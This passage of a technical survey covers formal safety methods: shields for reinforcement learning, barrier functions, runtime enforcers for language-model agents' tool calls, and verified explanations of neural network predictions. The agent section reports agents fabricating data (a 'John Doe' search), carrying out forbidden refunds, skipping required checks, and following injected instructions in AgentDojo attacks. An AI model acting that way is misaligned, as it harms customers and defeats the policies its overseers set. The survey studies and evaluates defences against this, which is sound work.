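In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get around the impossibility result by requiring more information from the learner. Before each step, the learner must assign every possible next state a budget, which is the highest probability of a violation allowed from that state onward. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. On the two roads, the learner starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1.

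Under mild assumptions, every policy that keeps to its budgets is safe, and every safe policy has budgets that permit it. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only the history and the current choice. However, the learner has to choose budgets as well as actions, and the researchers use a heuristic to choose the budgets.

### Continuous systems

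Real cars have continuous positions and speeds, so a program can't go through their states one by one. No algorithm can compute a shield with minimal interference for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete jumps (the problem is undecidable), so engineers approximate or accept more interference.

One approximation divides the state space into a grid of cells and solves the safety game on the cells. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. In its example, a player must keep a ball bouncing. The player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to swing, and a swing only works if the ball is at least four metres up. To find which cells can follow which, the tool simulates the motion from evenly spaced points in each cell. With four points per dimension, each cell needs 16 simulations per action for the ball, which has two variables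 (position and speed), but 4,096 for a system with six variables.

If the simulations miss a possible transition, the shield may allow an unsafe action. The tool's users check the finished shield statistically by running more simulations, but this gives much weaker evidence of safety than solving a game on an exact model.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, combines an untrusted controller that performs well with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A switch hands control to the backup before the system can leave the region from which the backup can keep it safe. This avoids computing a full set of allowed actions. If the toy car's backup is full braking, this region is the shield's winning region. A gentler backup that brakes only on every second step needs a distance of 6 instead of 3 to stop from speed 3, so it has to take over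 at gap 7 instead of gap 4. In general, Simplex interferes more than an ideal shield because it relies on one particular backup, but engineers only have to prove that this backup works.

A control barrier function corrects the control signal gradually instead of switching. It is a function h of the state x that is non-negative on a set of safe states and negative outside it. A control input u is allowed if

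ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h(0) ≥ 0, it stays at or above h(0) · e^(−αt), so the system never leaves the safe set. At each moment, a filter applies the allowed input closest to the one that the learner proposed.

Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and must stay at least 2 metres from a fixed obstacle. With the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, a suitable function is

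h = d − 2 − v²/10,

where v²/10 is the stopping distance. If u is the acceleration, then ḣ = −v − vu/5, and the inequality becomes u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v. At 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, h is 8. With α = 1, the car must already brake at 1 m/s² or more. With α = 2, it may still accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At a gap of 12 metres h is 0, and the car must brake fully whatever the value of α.

Finding h is the difficult part. It has to include the speed, because the simpler function d − 2 changes at the rate −v, which doesn't depend on u, so the inequality couldn't require the car to brake. At least one possible input must also satisfy the inequality in every safe state. Full braking always does in this example, but such a function is much harder to find for a robot with many joints. According to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, one method for safe learning uses only affine barrier functions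 (linear functions plus a constant), which are easy to compute but make the system overly cautious.

### Effects on learning

Shields can speed up learning because the learner doesn't have to crash to find out what to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. The shielded learner never collided and needed only a fraction of the training time that the unshielded one took to earn a similar reward.

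In the other experiment, wind could push the drone into a building. A shield that tolerated no risk forced the drone into a long detour and reduced its final reward. Shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings at a slightly larger distance. Drones with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk.

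Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal across slippery tiles beside lava. The penalty for falling in was as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% per decision earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so the penalty alone did not make it safe.

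These results are averages over five runs each, in small grid worlds that the shields' models describe accurately. A shield can also slow learning, because the learner could have learned something useful about the task from some of the unsafe states. There is some evidence from larger environments, where Giacobbe and co-authors wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and used shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead. The 2022 survey called the resulting agents the safest available for these games.

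### Synthesis time

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of the model, but adding a variable with ten possible values can make the model ten times larger. Heck and colleagues computed the minimal risks for the larger drone grid, which has 87,000 states, in under a second. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, while TempestPy stores each state individually and is limited to small models.

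Another option is to analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. This avoids computing the whole shield in advance, but the analysis is not guaranteed to finish before the next decision. It therefore suits systems that can safely wait, but not, for example, a moving car.

### Dependence on the environment model

A shield's guarantee is proved only for its model, and the real environment may behave differently. Minimal interference makes this worse because it leaves no margin for error. For example, the shield allows the toy car to keep its speed of 3 at gap 7. If the car then brakes fully, it stops at gap 1, but if the supposedly fixed obstacle rolls 1 closer during this time, the car hits it. A more restrictive shield would have prevented the collision by making the car brake earlier.

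Errors in the probabilities are the easiest to deal with. Suppose engineers test the brakes 20 times on the wet road and they work every time. The estimated failure rate is zero, and a shield based on it makes no allowance for brake failure. Yet a true failure rate of 10% would produce this result about 12% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a confidence interval, which here runs from 0 to about 17% at the 95% level. Their shield uses the worst-case probabilities within the intervals. If all the intervals contain the true values, it keeps the total risk below the limit in the real environment too.

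The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it throughout, but with too few samples the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. When one could, it reduced the learner's reward. Each measured safety level comes from only 15 test episodes per training run, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

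The intervals can't show what is missing from the model, because a transition that never occurs in the samples may still be possible, however many samples there are. The researchers therefore assume either that they know all possible transitions or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. They also drew their samples from a simulator, so for a real car the intervals would not account for how the simulator differs from the road.

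The system's sensors may not be enough to determine its exact state. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use shields that track every state the system could be in and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, if the toy car is at speed 3 and its sensors can't distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 7, it must brake, because keeping its speed is safe only if the gap is at least 7. The method needs only a list of the possible transitions, not their probabilities.

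The method takes a lot of computation, though, because n states can form 2^n − 1 different sets of possibilities. Computing the shield took 18 seconds for a maze with 65 states and 105 minutes for one with 257. With 401 states, it did not finish within the time limit. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the maze into parts, compute a shield for each, and allow only actions that every shield allows. This took 27 minutes for the maze with 401 states. Across their four tasks, the largest model they could handle by dividing it had 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest they could handle whole.

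The true state must still be among those the shield checks. Suppose a camera network estimates the gap at 12, with an assumed error of at most 1, but the true gap is 6. At speed 3, the shield allows the car to accelerate. The car then has speed 4 and a gap of 2, and can no longer stop in time. The temporal monitor on the runway fails in the same way when perception is confident but wrong.

A monitor can at least check whether the environment still behaves as the model assumes. Fulton and Platzer's method, described in the 2022 survey, uses such a check. While the assumptions hold, the learner may take only actions proved safe. Once the environment departs from the model, the learner may take other actions, but it can be rewarded for returning to states that the model covers. These rewards make unsafe behaviour less likely but do not rule it out.

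## Enforcement on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search, a payment system or a command line. The model writes a tool call as text, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's prompt. Enforcers for these agents usually check each proposed call against the earlier calls. They rarely solve a game against the environment, as shields do, because nobody can list everything that customers, web pages and other programs might do in response.

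This is less of a handicap than it would be for a moving car, because an agent that makes no call for ten seconds rarely does any harm. Most enforcers for agents follow the same steps:

1. The model proposes a call, and the enforcer records it as an event with the tool's name and arguments.
2. The enforcer adds the event provisionally to the trace and checks the policy.
3. If the trace can still satisfy the policy, the call runs, and the enforcer adds its result to the event.
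4. If not, the enforcer removes the event from the trace. It then either refuses the call, usually with an explanation to the model, or makes the model generate another one.

### A refund policy step by step

Take the policy "no refund before the customer's identity is verified". Let r be true when a call pays a refund, and v when a call successfully verifies the customer. The obvious formula is ¬r U v, which has the same shape as "the car must not move until its sensors are calibrated". But "until" also requires v to happen at some point. A customer who asks about delivery times and leaves would break the policy without ever requesting a refund. The formula therefore needs a second option:

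(¬r U v) ∨ G ¬r

In words, either there is no refund until verification, or there is no refund at all. As in the calibration example, the monitor starts in "waiting". From there, a verification moves it to "verified" and a refund moves it to "broken", and it never leaves either state.

Suppose an agent makes these four calls:

| | Proposed call | Verdict if the call runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
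| 1 | Look up a product | inconclusive | allow |
| 2 | Refund order 17 | false | refuse |
| 3 | Check the customer's email address | true, if the address matches | allow |
| 4 | Refund order 17 | true | allow |

The refused refund must be removed from the trace, because the verdict "false" is final and would otherwise block everything after it. At call 3, v depends on the tool's response, so the verdict stays inconclusive until the response arrives. If the session ended after call 1, the trace would satisfy the formula because it contains no refund.

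However, the formula stays true after call 3 whatever the agent does next, even if it refunds somebody else's order. The letters r and v don't record whose identity the agent verified or whose order it refunded. A useful policy has to compare these values, and the available systems do this in different ways.

### Rules, solvers, contracts and predictions

Each rule in AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For the refund policy, the trigger is a proposed refund, the predicate is "the customer is not verified", and the action is to refuse. Such rules are easy to read, but *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that AgentSpec evaluates each rule only when its trigger occurs and can't trace a particular file or value back through earlier calls.

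*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which translates policies into first-order logic. This logic can refer to the values inside calls, so the refund policy becomes "for every refund of an order o, there is an earlier verification that returned the owner of o". Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database. It then checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the policy, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once.

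Agent-C runs this check while the model is generating. If the model writes a forbidden refund call, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the same call. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which companies that host closed models don't fully provide. For closed models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. If all attempts fail, it records an error, which the model sees at the next step. Kamath and colleagues prove that the trace still satisfies the formulas after every call Agent-C allows.

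VIGIL also uses an SMT solver, but it checks the trace as it stands. It is mainly used with agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that often come with written rules. On a finite trace, "there is an earlier verification" becomes a finite list of options. If the agent proposes a refund as its fourth call, then call 1, 2 or 3 must have verified the owner of the order. If none of them did according to the recorded facts, those facts contradict the requirement, and the solver identifies the refund as the offending call. VIGIL makes one such query for each rule. The trace must be complete, because a verification missing from it is taken not to have happened.

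*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses each policy as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that the permission service returns valid data and guarantee that the agent pays no refund above $42 or before approval. Each part is an LTLf formula that the monitor updates after every event, so the computation needed for a check doesn't grow with the length of the trace. Comparisons such as "amount ≤ 42" are evaluated before the update, so the logic handles only true and false values. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks it and can send the agent instructions on what to do instead.

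Contracts can also require something to happen later, such as a confirmation after every refund. An unfinished trace can't violate this requirement, so the monitor waits until the session is about to end and then reminds the agent of any missing confirmation. If the agent still doesn't send it, the monitor can only report the violation.

ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated risk of a future violation exceeds a threshold. It estimates the risk with a Markov chain, a model of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which it learns from earlier runs. Suppose that in 40% of the past sessions in which an agent opened an order without verifying the customer, it later tried to refund that order. With a threshold of 30%, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the agent opened the order. Intervening early can help when the last step before a violation is too late for a clean correction,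 but it also interrupts the 60% of sessions in which the agent would not have tried to refund the order. The probabilities describe the agent that produced the recorded runs, so a new model or prompt may change them, while the refund formula would stay the same.

### Benchmark results

Each system's figures in this table come from its own developers, except those for AgentSpec. The AgentSpec figures come from the developers of two competing systems, who had to write the AgentSpec rules themselves.

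| System | Test | Agent models | Result | False refusals or alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | τ-bench, 165 tasks | Qwen3 (8B to 32B), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no violations | – | 147 s per task with Qwen3-32B |
| AgentSpec, run by Kamath and colleagues | τ-bench, 165 tasks | Qwen3 (8B to 32B) | 65–86% of tasks without a violation | – | 76 s per task with Qwen3-32B |
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs | several, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | caught 69 of 72 violating runs | 8 of 80 compliant runs | 0.27 s per run, or 4.4 s with policy translation |
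| AgentSpec, run by Li and colleagues | the same 152 runs | the same | caught 34 of 72 | 12 of 80 compliant runs | – |
| Contracts | SOPBench, 280 tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | handled 98% of forbidden requests correctly | success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90% | 0.135 s per task |

τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written policy, and a task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

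Agent-C's perfect record is expected from the proof. The record shows that the software works as designed, but not that the formulas capture everything in the written policy. The effect on task completion is more informative. Kamath and colleagues count a task as useful only if the agent completes it without breaking the policy. On the shop tasks, the share of useful tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, it rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, an increase within the variation between trials.

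These gains don't necessarily mean that the agents became better at the tasks. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in only 37.7% of the shop tasks, so its score couldn't exceed 37.7% however many tasks it completed. Some of its improvement may come from tasks it could already complete, but only by breaking a rule. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), even though about a fifth of AgentSpec's runs broke the policy.

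Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. In the 17 tasks set in the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without enforcement carried out the harmful request in 29% of them, although the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, no model did so in any of the 34 tasks. Agent-C added 44% to the time that Qwen3-32B needed by itself. Part of this delay may come from longer conversations, since an agent that has to verify customers makes more calls.

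VIGIL's figures measure detection in finished runs, so they don't show whether an agent would have completed its task after a refusal. The base-rate problem also applies here. If only 1% of runs contained a violation, instead of almost half as on this benchmark, about 9% of the alarms would be real. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, the researchers confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts. In one of these runs, the instructions told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or outdated, but the agent used the tool even though the version check had not confirmed a suitable version.

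Xiao and colleagues tested contracts on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Without enforcement, the agent handled 32% of the forbidden requests correctly. Putting the rules in the prompt raised this to 94%, but the agent then completed only 64% of the permitted tasks. When a second language model judged every call, the agent handled 98% of the forbidden requests correctly but completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. With contracts, it also handled 98% of the forbidden requests correctly, and it completed 90% of the permitted tasks. In recorded runs from 23 other models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for the rest. The system builds on open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

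The second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an email or search result contains instructions from an attacker. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, the contracts would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, adding 0.16 milliseconds per call. But their list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a company would have to get this information from somewhere else. A variant that reached 0.79% was tested on the same attacks from which its rules were learned, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop new attacks.

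Violation rates also depend on which rules a study counts. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues found no task that Claude 3.7 completed without breaking a rule in all four attempts. But in 97–99% of its successful runs, the model had broken a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which is much less serious than refunding the wrong person.

### The verifier tax

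A refusal blocks one action, but the agent still has to find an acceptable way to help the customer. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore separate the overall success rate from the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes without a violation. If an agent completes 25 of 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 24 of those 25, its success rate is 25% and its safe success rate is 1%. Kamath and colleagues' measure of useful tasks is the safe success rate for the rules they encoded.

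The study covers 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, with each of 165 tasks run three times for every combination of two small open models and three agent designs. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B, with about 9 billion. In the simplest design, the model calls tools directly. In the other two, the same model plays three roles under different prompts: a planner proposes the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier approves or rejects it. Only one of these two gives the verifier the shop's or airline's safety rules.

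The verifier was a prompted language model rather than a formal monitor, so it gives no formal guarantee about what it lets through. The design also deliberately lets the last proposal through after three rejections in one turn, so that the conversation can continue. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, so it explains very little of the result.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
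|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with a verifier that did not have the rules. The "verifier tax" in the title is the extra computation, with episodes that had a verifier using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls.

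Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet few tasks ended in safe success. The table shows that safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and that adding one barely changed how many tasks the agents completed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, attributes the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes, but this does not explain why the rate was already so low without a verifier.

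One likely reason is that the verifier's prompt required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. The most common violation was fabricated data, which an agent can easily enter in such a search. In one episode, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The 94% therefore probably leaves out many of the violations the researchers' audit later counted.

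The agents also recovered poorly from rejections, failing to find a compliant alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. When the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, which suggests that more attempts would hardly have helped.

Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are very different. With Agent-C, even Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than both models in the verifier study, completed 42.1% of the shop tasks without a violation. The formal checker probably explains part of the difference, since it applies the rules exactly and blocks every violating call. But without any enforcement, Qwen3-8B already completed 11.3% and GPT-OSS-20B completed 0%, so the two studies differ in more than the checker. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The studies also define violations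 differently. Agent-C's published rule for looking up an order requires an earlier email search that returned the order's owner, but does not require that the customer supplied the email address. A fair comparison would run both checkers with the same models and the same simulated customer, and apply one audit to all of the traces.

The newest agent model in these tests is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced some of VIGIL's recorded runs. Agent-C's results suggest that stronger models will need fewer corrections in ordinary use. Without enforcement, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 92% and 93% of ordinary tasks, compared with 23–38% for the Qwen3 models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it on only 24% of forbidden requests, a lower rate than any of the Qwen3 models. A more capable model may also recover better from a refusal, but neither study isolates this effect.

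Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, and that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from one study and needs independent replication.

### What a policy on tool calls misses

**False arguments.** An enforcer can read a call's arguments but usually cannot check whether they are true. The search for "John Doe", for example, is a well-formed call to a permitted tool. A policy may also rely on events that the agent itself produces. In the Agent-C experiments, a special tool records that the customer has approved an action. A formula can require this record before a refund, but the formula still holds if the agent makes the record without asking the customer. The runway monitor had the same problem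 when it relied on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position.

Checking where values come from would help. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. For a customer's name or email address, the check would also have to accept values the customer typed. It would then block an invented name such as "John Doe", but not an impostor who types a real customer's details.

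A tool call that the contracts allow can still do harm. For example, a refund can go to the right customer, for the right amount and after verification, even though the customer never returned the goods. Among the AgentDojo attacks that got past the contracts, 18% led to a tool call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

An agent can intend the right edit and still change the wrong code, as Althoubi (2026) shows in *Look Before You Leap* with 640 edits to program files. Some edits identified the code to replace by its line numbers. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong lines without any error message. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never did this, because they failed visibly when the quotation didn't match. A policy can therefore prevent many silent errors by allowing only edits that quote the code they replace.

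Althoubi also tested a checker for shell commands. Checking a command's syntax and whether its program exists caught half of the invalid commands without any false alarms. Adding a check of the command's options raised the share caught to 95.8%, but the checker then also flagged 10% of the valid commands. It tests only whether a command is valid, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes every check.

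**Effects outside the trace.** One of the three violations that VIGIL missed happened inside a script that the agent ran, and the trace contained only the call to that script. The script, whose name suggested a secure archive, wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check between the two steps. Similarly, 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that the contracts missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, while others made it put the attacker's text in its reply to the user.

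Other programs can also change the situation between the check and the action. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that nothing else modifies the data its policies refer to. If two agents handle the same order at once, each may find that no refund has been paid and then pay one.

Li and colleagues suggest recording more of what happens inside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent's programs run. This would make the script's file operations visible to the enforcer. But someone would have to write rules for individual file writes and deletions, which ordinary programs perform constantly and usually for legitimate reasons.

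## Explaining single predictions with formal guarantees

When an enforcer blocks a tool call, its developers can look up the rule that the call would have broken. A learned model that rejects a loan application has no written rule to look up, but the applicant may still want a reason. Most explanation tools estimate how important each input feature was. A formal explanation is instead a claim about one prediction that a verifier can prove, for example that the values of certain features guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

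### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee the prediction. For a model f and an input x, a set A of features guarantees the prediction if

for every x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in A, then f(x′) = f(x).

The set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of features whose change can alter the prediction:

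there is an x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if there is a guarantor. Ana has a high income, no past default and no guarantor, so the model approves her loan. Her high income and lack of a past default together guarantee approval, with or without a guarantor. No single feature or other pair of features does, so {income, default} is her only abductive explanation. A low income or a past default alone would lead to a refusal, so her contrastive explanations are {income} and {default}.

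Ben is like Ana but also has a guarantor. The guarantor alone is enough for approval, so Ben's approval has a second abductive explanation. He would be refused only if he lost the guarantor and also had a low income or a default.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {income, default} | {income, default}, {guarantor} |
| Contrastive | {income}, {default} | {income, guarantor}, {default, guarantor} |

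Each row of the table determines the other. A set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when changing the other features cannot alter it, which means that no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside the set. In other words, the set shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

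For Ana, a set that hits both {income} and {default} must contain both features. For Ben, {guarantor} hits both of his contrastive explanations, and so does {income, default}. Conversely, a set that hits both {income, default} and {guarantor} must contain the guarantor and one of the other two features. A program can use this relationship to list all explanations, because each one it finds narrows the search for the rest, but the list can be exponentially long.

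These guarantees can reveal bias. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases. An ordinary explanation might list only the patient's lesions even though the diagnosis also depends on skin tone. If an abductive explanation lists only the lesions, changing the skin tone provably cannot change the diagnosis, although the proof covers only that patient.

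### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find one abductive explanation is to start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time:

1. Pick the next feature and free it, along with all features freed so far.
2. Ask a verifier whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

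Suppose the algorithm takes Ben's features in the order guarantor, income, default. It frees the guarantor, because Ben's income and default record still guarantee approval. Freeing either of those as well would allow a refusal, so both stay fixed and the algorithm returns {income, default}. If it takes the features in the order income, default, guarantor, it frees the first two and returns {guarantor}.

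One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add ways to change the prediction, so a feature that had to stay fixed earlier still has to stay fixed at the end. With n features, the algorithm makes n verifier calls instead of checking all 2^n sets, so a 28 × 28 pixel image takes 784 calls.

Each call can be slow. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, deciding whether the prediction can change is NP-complete. Explanations are easier to compute for some simpler models, such as naive Bayes classifiers. The result is only minimal, so a smaller explanation may exist, as Ben's case shows. Finding the smallest one can require searching through exponentially many minimal ones.

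### Restriction to a neighbourhood

VeriX applies the deletion algorithm to image networks, but it lets the free pixels vary only by up to ε from their original values and tries the least sensitive pixels first. It estimates sensitivity by blanking or inverting each pixel and measuring the effect on the network's confidence.

The restriction makes verification easier because the verifier has to cover a much smaller set of inputs, but it also weakens the guarantee. With ε = 5%, the guarantee doesn't cover an image in which a free pixel changes by 6%. The explanation's size also depends on ε. For one handwritten 0, the network was locally robust at ε = 1%, so every pixel was free and the explanation was empty. As ε rose to 100%, more and more pixels had to stay fixed.

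Wu and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that can in principle settle every such question. On MNIST digits with ε = 5%, the average explanation had 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. Trying the pixels in random order raised the average to 294 pixels. On GTSRB traffic signs with ε = 0.5%, the average explanation had 357 of the 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds.

Anchors, a heuristic tool that selects whole segments of an image, took only 13 seconds per digit and 26 per sign, but its explanations had more pixels and no guarantee. When the researchers overlaid the rest of the image with other images 1,000 times, the prediction stayed the same for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. They contrast this with 100% for VeriX, but that figure covers only much smaller changes, of up to ε.

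Verified explanations often include pixels that look unimportant. For a handwritten 2, VeriX kept parts of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. For TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network, VeriX kept empty parts of the taxiway as well as the painted line.

A later version, VeriX+, frees pixels in batches. It checks whether half of the pixels can be free at once and splits that half again if they can't. This takes two calls if all pixels turn out to be free, but more calls than testing the pixels one by one if none do. VeriX+ also orders the pixels by how far a change of up to ε in each one could lower the score of the predicted class.

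Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two versions with ε = 5% for digits and 1% for the other images:

| Network | Pixels per image | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
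| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

These networks are very small. The fully connected ones for MNIST and GTSRB have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, with about 8,000 and 31,000 parameters respectively. Verifiers can handle some far larger networks, but explaining the prediction for a single image takes many verifier calls.

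### Abstraction

A faster verifier can replace the exact one. It uses only bounds on the network's outputs, a form of abstraction, and never splits the problem into cases. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the prediction can change, the algorithm has to keep the pixel in the explanation even though it may be irrelevant. The explanation still guarantees the prediction but may not be minimal. When Wu, Wu and Barrett used such a verifier in VeriX, the time per digit fell from 175 to 106 seconds and the explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels. At the smaller ε used for traffic signs, the faster verifier made little difference to time or explanation size.

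*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the bounds to free many pixels at once. Pixels that are irrelevant individually may matter together. Ben, for example, still gets the loan if he loses either his guarantor or his high income, but not if he loses both. FAME therefore adds up the largest effect each pixel could have.

Suppose the bounds put the predicted class ahead of class 1 by at least 10 and ahead of class 2 by at least 20. Changing pixel a could reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8, pixel b by up to 7 and 4, and pixel c by up to 3 and 3. FAME compares the largest share of either lead that each pixel could use up, and frees the pixel with the smallest such share first. This is c (30% of the lead over class 1), followed by a (40% of the lead over class 2). Together, c and a could reduce the leads by up to 5 and 11. Adding b could bring the reduction for class 1 to 12,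 which exceeds the lead of 10, so b stays fixed. FAME then recomputes tighter bounds, assuming that only a limited number of the remaining pixels vary, and repeats the process. An optional last stage runs VeriX+ with the exact verifier to remove any pixels that were kept unnecessarily because of the bounds.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME without the exact stage | FAME with the exact stage |
|---|---|---|---|
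| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The gain in speed is convincing because both methods ran on the same machine. The gain in size is less certain, because the VeriX+ paper had reported explanations of 180 and 101 pixels on the two MNIST networks for the same ε, smaller than any FAME achieved. The two studies may, however, have averaged over different images.

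Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were very loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes per image. They report only 241 free pixels for the complete procedure, but its extra steps cannot reduce the number of free pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. By either average, the explanation contains more than half of the image.

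### Targeted explanations

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that lets the user choose which wrong class to check, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. For example, a car is in more danger if it takes a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit than if it takes it for a no-passing sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the chosen class's score. It then looks for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by up to ε without the chosen class overtaking the predicted one.

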